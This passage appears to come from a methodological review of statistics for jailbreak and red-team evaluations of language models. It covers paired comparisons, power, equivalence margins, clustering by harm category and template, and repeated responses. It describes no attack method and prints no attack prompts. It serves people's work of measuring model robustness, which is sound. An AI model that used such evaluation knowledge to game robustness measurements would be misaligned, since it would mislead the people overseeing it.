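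Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, compared models with compressed versions of the same models but could not run a paired test on their own data because they had not kept the result for each item.

The remedy costs almost nothing. An evaluator can release a file with one row per behavior and one column per model, which lets anyone compare any pair of models, including models tested later on the same list. If the responses are too dangerous to publish, the judge's verdicts alone are enough. Miller asks for somewhat less, namely the paired difference, its standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation. The correlation r is useful by itself because it turns two separate standard errors into the paired one:

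standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B )

The four counts in the table above would fit in one line of a paper and allow an exact test as well.

### Comparisons on very few behaviors

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations from single rates to pairs of models, again with 3 to 100 questions. For independent results, the normal-approximation interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than it should have on small sets, while Fisher's exact test gave intervals that were too wide. They consider Newcombe's unpaired interval a better frequentist method but say that standard libraries lack it, although the Python package statsmodels includes it.

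Their preferred method draws thousands of values from each model's Bayesian posterior and computes the differences. It needs only the totals, and it gives the probability that one true rate exceeds the other, which is usually what readers want to know. For 30 and 44 successes on 200 behaviors, uniform priors give a 96% probability that B's true rate is higher. Like the unpaired test, the calculation treats the two models' outcomes as independent, so it does not account for any correlation that arises from testing both on the same behaviors.

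Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired results whose correlation was usually positive. On small sets, every non-Bayesian interval they tried fell well short of its nominal coverage. They recommend a paired Bayesian model, with the unpaired version as an acceptable substitute. The non-Bayesian methods they describe for this setting are the normal approximation and the bootstrap, so the result is not evidence against Tango's interval. On sets of 100 or more behaviors with at least about two dozen discordant ones, the choice of method is unlikely to change the conclusion.

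### How large a gap a test can detect

An evaluator who plans a comparison needs to know whether the behavior set is large enough to reveal a difference of the size that matters. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of behaviors that a two-proportion test needs for each model is

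n = ( 1.96 √( 2 p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84 √( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) )² / δ²

where δ is the true gap, p̄ is the average of the two true rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. To distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 15%, this gives 686, or about 690 behaviors per model. No set in common use for text attacks is that large.

For a paired comparison, the formula depends on the discordant share d instead of the two rates:

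n = ( 1.96 √d + 0.84 √( d − δ² ) )² / δ²

The discordant share, meaning the share of behaviors on which the attack succeeds against only one of the two models, cannot be smaller than the difference between their success rates. If the models' outcomes are unrelated, it equals p_A + p_B − 2p_A p_B, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses as the upper end of the range. For success rates of 10% and 15%, the range is 5% to 22%. If the discordant share is 22%, a paired comparison needs about 690 behaviors to detect the difference, the same as an unpaired one. If the discordant share is 10%, it needs about 310.

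Zhuang and colleagues use a simpler version that slightly overstates the requirement. The smallest detectable gap is at most 2.8 √(d/n), or 8.9 points for 100 items of which 10% are discordant. The table below, calculated with the fuller formulas, shows the smallest true gap, in percentage points, that a test detects with 80% power.

| Behaviors | Unpaired, lower rate 10% | Unpaired, lower rate 40% | Paired, 20% discordant | Paired, 10% discordant |
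|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.7 | 27.6 | 17.3 | none |
| 100 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

With 50 behaviors and a 10% discordance rate, no gap between the models is detectable with 80% power. The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant behaviors, and 50 behaviors yield only five on average. Even if every discordant behavior favored the same model, the power would be 38%.

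These values assume that behaviors are independent and that each gets one response. Clustering among behaviors raises the values, and repeated responses to each behavior can lower them. A true gap of about 70% of the listed value still gives a significant result roughly half the time.

The discordant share, meaning the share of behaviors on which two models get different results, depends on which models are compared, so the same behavior set can detect much smaller differences for some pairs than for others. An updated version of a model will usually fail on many of the same behaviors as its predecessor, and a paired test can then detect a gap of a few points. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a gain of 3.0 points was more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of items, because the systems compared for the smaller gain disagreed less often.

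Nobody knows the discordant share before the test. Zhuang and colleagues assumed 10%, which made the smallest detectable change on their 500 items 4.0 points, larger than any change they observed (at most 3.2 points). Had they assumed 5%, the limit would have been 2.8 points, and the 3.2-point change would have exceeded it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest estimating how often two models agree from a separate validation set or from earlier comparisons. They then simulate many datasets with that level of agreement and count how often the planned test is significant. They also warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap, since that gap is itself subject to chance. For attacks, a pilot run on a few dozen behaviors outside the main set could supply the estimate of agreement.

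Small test sets were a problem in language research well before anyone measured jailbreaks. Card and colleagues examined nine test sets and found that the improvements researchers claimed on the three smallest were typically much smaller than those sets could reliably detect. On the smallest, with 147 items, the average claimed gain was 1.7 points, but a gain had to be at least 5.3 points to be detectable with 80% power. They estimated that 46% of the reported improvements they examined came from adequately powered comparisons.

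*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for systems that direct user requests, is an example of cautious reporting. On its 322 test items, the five best fine-tuned systems disagree with one another on 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points. No two of the five differ by more than 2.8 points, so none of the gaps between them is detectable at that level. Each of the twelve languages has only about 26 items, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

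Differences are harder to detect when success rates are low, because even halving a low rate produces only a small gap in percentage points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model with a harm rate of 1% to one with a rate of 0.5%. In its simulations, a test had 18.7% power to detect the difference with 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench's text set, and 22.6% with 520, the size of AdvBench. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power. Kaur treats the two models' results as independent. In the best case for pairing, where the safer model fails only on behaviors that the other model also fails on, about 1,600 behaviors would be enough, which is still three times the size of AdvBench.

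Miller concludes that new test sets should contain at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on an example with continuous scores, a correlation of 0.5 between models and a target difference of 3 points, for which he calculates that 969 questions are needed. However, the variance of the paired difference in this example is 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the formula gives about 730. His general point still holds, since even 730 is more than any of the attack sets discussed here contains.

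### Why significant gaps from small sets are too large

A significant result from a weak test tends to overstate the true gap. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 15%, and an evaluator tests each model on a separate set of 100 behaviors. The standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, so an observed gap must be at least about 9 points to be significant. The test detects the difference about 19% of the time, and every time it does, the observed gap is at least 1.8 times the true one. The average significant gap is 11.7 points, or 2.3 times the true gap. With 400 behaviors per model, the test detects the difference 57% of the time, and the average significant gap falls to 6.6 points.

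Statisticians call this a Type M error, for magnitude. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, which here would mean calling the less robust model the more robust one. Both errors get worse as power falls. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives a simulated example in which significant results overstate the true effect fivefold and 6% of them have the wrong sign. In the example with 100 behaviors, fewer than 1% of significant results have the wrong sign, so exaggeration is the main danger for attack success rates at this scale.

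A significant difference on a small set of behaviors is little evidence that the true difference is large, because only unusually extreme estimates pass the significance threshold. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, calls such an apparent lucky shot a statistical artifact. Card and colleagues point out that selective publication spreads the error through a literature, because readers see the exaggerated gaps and not the ordinary ones. A team that repeats a surprising comparison on a new set of behaviors should expect a smaller gap, even if both studies were done well.

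A confidence interval gives some protection by showing how little the study established about the size of the gap. For an observed gap of 11 points on 100 behaviors per model, the interval would extend from about 2 to about 20 points. It does not remove the bias, because it is centered on an estimate that was published because it was large.

### Showing that two models are about equally robust

Developers often want to show that there is no difference, for instance that an update has not made a model easier to attack. A result of "no significant difference" cannot support that claim. In the pattern with little overlap, the exact p-value of 0.09 is not significant, yet the interval includes a true rate for B that is 14 points higher than A's. A developer could even make a nonsignificant result more likely by testing on fewer behaviors.

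In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks how large a change any study could have missed when it reports no change. The paper compares two independent samples from the same model to check that the measured difference is zero, and it bounds how large a shift could go undetected when a study finds "no change".

An evaluator can use an equivalence test to check whether two models' attack success rates are close enough to treat as the same. The evaluator first states a margin m, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least m in one direction or the other, whereas the usual null hypothesis is that there is no gap. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and declares the models equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and m. The level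 is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

An evaluator might treat two versions of a model as equivalent if their attack success rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. On 400 behaviors, the attack succeeds 40 times against the old version and 42 times against the new one, including 10 behaviors where it succeeds only against the old version and 12 where it succeeds only against the new one. The 90% Tango interval for the increase is −1.5 to 2.6 points, so the versions are equivalent within the margin. On 100 behaviors, the attack might succeed 10 times against the old version and 11 times against the new one, including 3 behaviors where it succeeds only against the old version and 4 where it succeeds only against the new one. The interval is then −3.9 to 6.1 points, and the evaluator cannot claim equivalence. McNemar's exact p-value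 is 0.83 in the large study and 1.0 in the small one, even though the small study provides weaker evidence of equality.

If only an increase in the success rate would matter, a one-sided version, which medical statisticians call a non-inferiority test, is enough. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes Nam's test as the standard for planning paired studies of this kind and notes that Tango's interval always agrees with it. For the update, the evaluator would check only that the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin.

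The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which the evaluator has to fix before seeing the data. A margin of 5 points may be reasonable when both rates are near 50%, but for a model with an ASR of 1%, it would allow a sixfold increase. Smaller margins require more behaviors. If two models are equally vulnerable, a test with 80% power needs about 8.6 d/m² behaviors, where d is the proportion of behaviors on which the models' outcomes differ and m is the margin, expressed as a proportion. When d is 10%, that is about 340 behaviors for a margin of 5 points and about 2,100 for a margin of 2 points.

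## Correlated outcomes within harm categories and attack templates

The formulas so far assume that behaviors are independent, meaning that the outcome on one gives no information about the outcome on another. Real behavior sets often violate this assumption. Developers train models to refuse by topic, so a model that refuses one request for malware will probably refuse another. Two differently worded requests for the same phishing email are close to a single request counted twice. Many attacks also insert each request into a template, a fixed piece of text such as a role-play scene. If a model has learned in training to refuse within that scene, nearly every prompt that uses it fails.

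In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses without an attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Kaur writes that benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, so the number of prompts overstates how much information they provide. Published tests often ignore this. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) computes intervals for seven models as if each model's 250 prompts were independent.

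### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of behaviors or prompts whose outcomes tend to agree, and the intraclass correlation r measures how strongly they agree. For yes-or-no outcomes with an overall rate p, it is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

r = (variance of the clusters' true rates) / ( p(1 − p) )

The value of r ranges from 0, where every cluster has the same true rate, to 1, where the attack succeeds on all of a cluster or none of it. Even small values imply sizable differences between clusters. With an overall rate of 30% and r = 0.1, the true rates of the categories have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14 percentage points.

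The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a rate. For clusters of m behaviors each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r

because each behavior shares its cluster with m − 1 others and has a correlation of r with each of them. For 100 behaviors in 10 categories of 10 with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The set then carries the information of 100/1.9, or about 53, independent behaviors. At an ASR of 50%, the standard error rises from 5.0 to 6.9 points.

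*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and recommends the average cluster size as an approximation when sizes differ. This approximation works if the sizes are similar. If two categories hold 30 behaviors each and eight hold 5 each, the average is still 10, but most behaviors are in the two large categories. The correct m is the sum of the squared sizes divided by n, which is 20 here, and the design effect is 2.9.

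The effective number of behaviors is also only a rough guide when successes are rare. If an attack never succeeds in testing, using 53 behaviors instead of 100 raises the upper limit on its true success rate from about 3% to 5.5%. Kaur advises against this substitution and recommends modeling the clusters directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each category's rate varies around the overall rate. For ten categories of ten behaviors each and r = 0.1, that model gives a limit of 4.2%.

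### The clustered standard error

An evaluator does not need to know r beforehand, because the results themselves contain information about it. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is 1 if the attack succeeds on behavior i of cluster c and 0 if not, and s̄ is the measured ASR. The sums run over every pair of different behaviors in the same cluster. A pair increases the variance if its outcomes agree and decreases it if they differ. At an ASR of 30%, two successes contribute 0.49, two failures 0.09, and a success with a failure −0.21. If outcomes within clusters are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If all outcomes in each cluster agree, the formula treats each cluster as a single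 observation.

The formula omits pairs from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent draws. Two categories that a model handles alike, such as malware and network intrusion, would violate that assumption. An evaluator who suspects this can merge them into one cluster.

### The gap between two models

To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same formula to the difference between their outcomes on each behavior (1, 0 or −1), so only the correlation of these differences matters. This correlation can be smaller or larger than the correlation of the outcomes.

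Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 10% in five categories and 50% in five others, with ten behaviors per category. For either model alone, the correlation r between outcomes in the same category is 0.19. If both models are weak in the same five categories, the category rates cancel in the difference, and the correlation of the differences is zero. If each model is weak where the other is strong, the correlation of the differences is 0.32. Assuming that outcomes are otherwise unrelated and that the categories are a sample, the standard error of the difference in overall rates is 5.8 percentage points in the first case and 13.9 in the second. The formula for two independent rates gives 6.5 points in both cases.

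A design effect from one model's outcomes can therefore mislead when used to compare models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individuals, four models answered the same 120 prompts. The design effect for a single rate was 5.9, but the study warns that applying it to a difference between models would correct in the wrong direction, because sharing prompts makes that difference more precise. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains many variants of each underlying question, and correcting for this clustering widens a model's interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models are not statistically separable, but the wide intervals for each model do not establish this, because all three answered the same variants.

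Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, directly measured the correlation of the differences within subjects on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Across nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the median correlation was 0.001 and the largest was 0.036. A subject has about 859 questions on average, so even a correlation of 0.036 gives a design effect of 31.5. The two models in that pair differ by 6.6 points overall, and a few subjects account for most of the gap. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 432 questions if they were independent, but with the clustering it takes 13,621, more than the test contains.

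### Are the categories fixed or sampled?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of the behaviors in five harm categories and on 50% in five others, with ten behaviors in each category. The ASR is 30%, but statisticians could defend three different standard errors for it.

| View of the categories | Squared standard error | Standard error (points) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | average of p_c(1 − p_c), divided by 100 | 4.1 | The average rate over these ten kinds of harm |
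| Ignored | 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 | 4.6 | The rate in a pool from which the evaluator drew 100 behaviors without regard to category |
| Sampled | variance of the ten category rates, divided by 10 | 6.7 | The rate for harmful requests of any kind, including kinds not on the list |

Here p_c is the measured rate in category c. If the categories are fixed, a repetition of the study would use the same ten with new behaviors in each, so differences between categories add no uncertainty. If they are sampled, a repetition would also draw new categories, which might include more of the vulnerable ones. For sampled categories, Miller's formula gives 6.3 points. The common correction for few clusters, which divides the sum of squared deviations by nine instead of ten, gives 6.7.

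The argument for treating categories as fixed is that nobody draws them at random. Mazeika and colleagues based HarmBench on companies' usage policies, and a company that prohibits ten kinds of use may care about exactly those ten. A later set written under the same policy would have the same categories, so the larger standard error of 6.7 points would account for variation that doesn't occur. Dividing a set into equal categories is a standard way to make a survey more precise, but using the larger standard error counts that division as a loss of precision.

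The argument for treating categories as a sample, as with behaviors, is that claims of robustness usually extend beyond the ones listed. Miller's formula and the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues both treat clusters as random draws, which suits the reading passages in Miller's main examples better than a list of policy headings. Kotawala's 14 subjects are a borderline case. Someone interested only in those subjects could keep the requirement of 432 questions, and Kotawala presents the clustered analysis as a sensitivity check rather than a final result.

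For harm categories, the choice should depend on the claim being made. A developer who reports compliance with its own policy can use 4.1 points, but one who makes an unqualified claim about robustness needs about 6.7. The choice is clearer for attack templates, because attackers can always write new ones. Readers can infer little about a sixth template from a rate averaged over five unless the error bars are calculated by treating the five as a sample.

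Treating categories as fixed also requires deciding how to weight them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that weighting requests equally differs from weighting categories equally when category sizes differ. If one category has 40 behaviors and an ASR of 50%, and another has 10 behaviors and an ASR of 10%, the overall ASR is 42% with equal weight per behavior and 30% with equal weight per category.

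Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a cluster. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 random groups, four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably, the same as without clustering. Six were too small when the clusters were subjects, and all nine were when the clusters were four groups based on difficulty. The difficulty groups come from the models' own results, so the grouping itself creates some of the correlation within them. An evaluator should choose clusters based on how the set was written, before looking at the outcomes.

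### Five to ten clusters

The clustered standard error is reliable when there are many clusters, but behavior sets usually have few categories. With ten categories, the formula in effect estimates a variance from ten numbers, and the estimate is typically off by nearly half its value. With five categories, it is typically off by about 70%. Without the correction mentioned above, the variance estimate is also too low on average, by 10% with ten categories and 20% with five. If the category averages follow a bell curve, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 uncorrected standard errors contains the true value about 90% of the time with ten categories and 85% with five.

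The simplest remedy is to calculate the rate in each cluster and treat those rates as the data. The interval is then their average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error, and is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five. For the dataset above, the interval is 30 ± 2.26 × 6.7, or about 15% to 45%, compared with 21% to 39% if the evaluator ignores the categories. To compare two models, the evaluator does the same with the difference between the models' success rates in each category. The method works best when clusters are similar in size and their rates are not close to zero. If the attack never succeeds in eight of ten categories, for example, the category rates are far from normally distributed.

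The number of standard errors used to build an interval can determine whether a result is significant. In one analysis, *ASCII Attack* (2026) treated eleven models as a sample instead of as fixed, which raised one effect's standard error from 0.025 to 0.47. The interval then excluded zero under the normal approximation but narrowly included it under a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

The wild cluster bootstrap simulates the gaps that would arise if the models were equally robust, instead of relying on the bell curve. For each cluster, the analyst tosses a coin and, on tails, reverses the sign of every difference in that cluster. Reversing them together preserves the correlation within the cluster. The analyst then recalculates the gap divided by its standard error, repeats the procedure many times, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the one from the original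 data.

With ten clusters, a computer can check all 1,024 patterns of signs. If the gaps in ten equal categories are −10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20 points, the average is 9 points. Of the 1,024 patterns, 48 give an average gap of at least 9 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.047. A t-test on the same gaps gives 0.019. The p-values differ partly because 40 of those 48 patterns tie exactly with the observed gap. With five clusters there are 32 patterns, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so this version of the test can never be significant at the 5% level. Versions that multiply by more than two values give p-values in finer steps. All of these versions assume that, without a true gap, a category is equally likely to favor either model by a given amount.

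A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, like the one in Chandrahas's library, also accounts for the correlation. But with five to ten clusters, it has the same weakness as the uncorrected formula, because it treats the spread among the observed clusters as the true spread.

No remedy can make up for having too few clusters, so the problem is best addressed when writing the behavior set. With r = 0.1, 100 behaviors in ten categories provide as much information as 53 independent ones, while 100 behaviors in 50 narrower groups of two provide as much as 91, provided the groups are independent of one another.

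### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model assumes that each category has its own true rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the categories and the distribution together, so each category's estimate draws on the others. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives a simple version:

estimate = overall rate + ( τ² / (τ² + σ²) ) × (measured rate − overall rate)

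Here τ² is the variance of the true rates across categories and σ² is the sampling variance of one category's measured rate. In the dataset above, the measured category rates have a variance of 0.044. About 0.019 of this is sampling variance (σ²), which leaves 0.026 for τ². The formula therefore adjusts the measured rates of 50% and 10% to about 41% and 19%. The corresponding estimate of r is 0.12, whereas the unadjusted rates would give 0.19.

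*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses a hierarchical model to compare two classifiers tested on many datasets. The model gives the probability that the classifiers are practically equivalent, and it has lower estimation error than averaging the results on each dataset separately. An evaluator could use harm categories in place of the datasets.

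Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated evaluations with clustered questions. They generated each evaluation in four steps:

- They drew the model's overall success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1.
- They drew a number d, which controls how similar the clusters are, from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
- They drew each cluster's rate from the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), whose mean is θ.
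- They drew a success or failure for each question according to its cluster's rate.

As in their other simulations, the sets had 3 to 100 questions. The Bayesian analysis draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the same distributions, weights each pair by how well it fits the number of successes in each cluster, and computes the interval for θ from the weighted pairs. Of the methods they tried, only this one produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every size. On small sets, intervals that ignored the clusters and intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error contained the true rate too rarely. The Bayesian intervals also did well when θ came from other distributions or was fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

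The result is good evidence against the clustered standard error on small sets, but weaker evidence for this Bayesian model. In the simulation, r equals 1/(d + 1), so the typical r is about 0.6, and values below 0.1 occur about once in 8,000 draws. Such strong clustering may suit questions about a single passage, but it is an odd assumption for broad harm categories. The analysis uses the simulation's distribution of d as its prior, and the checks varied θ but not d. On the ten-category dataset, that prior pulls the estimate of r to roughly 0.25, twice the estimate from the data alone, which makes the interval too wide. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but they did not test a t-distribution on cluster rates or the wild cluster bootstrap.

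A prior that allows weak clustering is easy to specify. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which models attack success across 363 prompts and 18 human raters, puts an exponential prior on the standard deviations between prompts and between raters, both on the log-odds scale. This prior's density is highest at zero, so the estimated standard deviations can be close to zero if prompts or raters hardly differ. With five to ten clusters, any prior will influence the interval, so an evaluator should report the result under at least two priors.

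### Every behavior under every template

Many evaluations run each of b behaviors under each of t templates. Every prompt then belongs to two clusters, one with the same behavior and one with the same template. If both are samples from wider populations, the squared standard error is

SE² = V_B / b + V_T / t + V_E / (b t)

V_B is the variance of the behaviors' average rates, V_T is the variance of the templates' average rates, and V_E is the remaining variance, including the effect of particular combinations of behavior and template.

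Suppose 100 behaviors are each tested under 5 templates, with an ASR of 30% and a total variance of 0.21, of which behaviors account for 20% and templates for 10%. The behavior, template and residual terms are then 0.00042, 0.0042 and 0.0003, and the standard error is 7.0 points. Treating the 500 prompts as independent would give 2.0 points, and clustering by behavior alone would give 2.7. The template term is the largest because there are only five templates. Ten times as many behaviors would lower the standard error only to 6.5 points, while five more templates would lower it to 5.2.

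If the claim covers only these five templates, the evaluator can drop the second term. When the evaluator compares two models on the same prompts, all three variances refer to the differences between the models' results, and a template that works equally well against both models adds nothing. The error is largest when templates affect the models differently, for example because one developer trained its model against some of them.

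When the variances are unknown, a two-way clustered standard error estimates the total. It adds the variance clustered by behavior to the variance clustered by template, then subtracts the ordinary variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. With five templates, the estimate is unreliable because there are so few clusters. The usual alternative is a hierarchical model with separate terms for behaviors and templates.

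### Measured correlations

There is no known published estimate of r within the harm categories of a safety set. The examples here use a value of 0.1, which Kaur's examples also assume. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading AI models and found that none reported how the outcomes depended on one another. The table gives values from other kinds of tests. The values for Miller's three tests are calculated from the reported standard errors and the average cluster sizes.

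| Test | Cluster | Average size | r | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagnosticIQ | Variants of one maintenance rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| DROP (Miller) | Questions on one passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (Miller) | One problem in several languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | Questions on one passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, differences (Kotawala) | Questions in one subject | 859 | 0.001 (median) | 1.9 |

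The pattern suggests that near-duplicates are a bigger problem than broad categories, although the last row concerns differences between models and the others concern outcomes. Even a weak correlation can matter when categories are large. In a set of 400 behaviors with eight categories of 50, Kotawala's largest correlation, 0.036, would give a design effect of 2.8, making the set equivalent to about 145 independent behaviors.

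The category rates in the MLCommons benchmark give an upper bound on r for harm categories. Without an attack, the rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31%, which limits r to about 0.11. Under attack, they ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, which limits r to about 0.01. With ten behaviors per category, those limits correspond to design effects of 2.0 and 1.1. But the rates combine results from several systems, so the differences between categories may be larger for a single model.

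Two studies of red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful responses, come closer to measuring clustering but do not report r for categories. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a variance in attack success of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants, on the log-odds scale. With the usual 3.29 added for chance in a single yes-or-no outcome, prompts account for about half of the variance not explained by the attack strategy, the model and similar factors. In the simulation in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), accounting for the instruction template and the risk domain raised the variance of predicted attack success from 0.228 to 0.243, and adding the remaining random effects, including the target model, raised it to 0.308.

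Evaluators already have the data to fill this gap. If the published file of verdicts included columns for category and template, anyone could calculate r, both for a single model's outcomes and for the differences between two models.

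## Chance in sampled responses and attack runs

If an evaluator records only one response per behavior, the measured attack success rate depends partly on chance in sampling those responses. Collecting several responses per behavior reduces this effect by an amount that depends on how success probabilities vary across behaviors. Repeated responses also make it easy to calculate an error bar that is far too small.

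### The variance with several responses per behavior

Suppose an evaluator draws n behaviors and collects K responses to each. Behavior i has success probability pᵢ, and its score sᵢ is the share of its K responses that the judge counts as successes. If p̄ is the true rate in the wider population, the score's distance from it has two parts:

sᵢ − p̄ = (pᵢ − p̄) + (sᵢ − pᵢ)

The term pᵢ − p̄ comes from the choice of behavior, and its variance is Var(p), the variance of the success probabilities across behaviors. The term sᵢ − pᵢ comes from chance in the responses. A single yes-or-no outcome has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of K independent outcomes has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. This term averages zero on every behavior, so it is uncorrelated with the other one and the variances add. The ASR is the average of n independent scores, which gives

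Var(ASR) = (1/n) [ Var(p) + (average of p(1 − p)) / K ]

With K = 1, the bracket equals p̄(1 − p̄), the usual formula. Extra responses shrink only the last term.

Two models can have the same true attack success rate of 20% with very different success probabilities on individual behaviors. At one extreme, the attack has a 0.2 probability of success on every behavior, while at the other it always succeeds on a fifth of the behaviors and never on the rest. With one response per behavior, the results look the same. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 100 behaviors.

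| Success probabilities | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every behavior | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Spread out, mostly near 0 or 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 on a fifth, 0 elsewhere | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The middle row assumes that the probabilities follow a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is a model's average accuracy, fits question-level results well on mathematics and programming tests. This distribution divides the variance equally between questions and responses, so repeating the questions can reduce the standard error by at most 29%.

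If the total number of responses is fixed, it is better to use them on new behaviors than on repeated tests of the same ones. The response term depends only on that total, nK, while the behavior term falls as the number of behaviors, n, rises. Testing 500 behaviors once is therefore at least as precise as testing 100 behaviors five times. Repeating tests makes sense when an evaluator has no more behaviors to add.

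The standard error is the standard deviation of the n scores divided by √n. It already includes both parts, but separating them is useful for planning. Suppose 100 behaviors have five responses each, the scores have a variance of 0.10, and the average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is 0.06. The standard error is √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points. On average, sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is (K − 1)/K times pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.06 × 5/4 = 0.075. Dividing this by the five responses gives 0.015, the variance due to response noise, which leaves 0.085 for Var(p). Twenty responses per behavior would lower the standard error only to 3.0 points, while doubling the number of behaviors would lower it to 2.2.

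Skipping the subtraction can cause large errors when comparing two models. Wang found that, on a mathematics test with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of question noise in a paired comparison was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Repetition in a paired comparison

For the gap between models A and B on the same behaviors, the formula becomes

Var(gap) = (1/n) [ Var(p_A − p_B) + (average of p_A(1 − p_A)) / K_A + (average of p_B(1 − p_B)) / K_B ]

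Pairing removes the variation in difficulty across behaviors that the two models share, but it can't remove response noise, because each model's responses are sampled independently. In the earlier example, both models have a success probability of 0.1 on half of 100 behaviors and 0.5 on the other half. Sampling ten responses per behavior instead of one lowers the standard error of the difference in success rates from 6.5 to 3.4 percentage points without pairing, and from 5.8 to 1.8 points with pairing.

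Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest significant difference between typical models is about 11 points with an unpaired test on single answers. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, response noise usually exceeded question noise.

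Miller calculates that on 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He again uses 1/9 for the question variance, but his assumptions imply 1/12, and the corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

It is unclear whether repeating attacks yields gains this large. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, where similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the attack works on different behaviors for each model, Var(p_A − p_B) is large and repetition helps much less.

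With several responses per behavior, the differences are fractions, so McNemar's test does not apply. The evaluator can use the standard error of the n differences, or randomly reverse the signs of those differences as in the wild cluster bootstrap, with each behavior as its own cluster.

### Counting responses as if they were behaviors

Miller warns against pooling all nK responses and putting that total into the formula for a single rate, because answers to the same question are not independent draws. Each behavior is a cluster of K responses, so the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)r, where r is Var(p) divided by p̄(1 − p̄). Kaplan also treats paraphrases of one question as a cluster and resamples whole questions.

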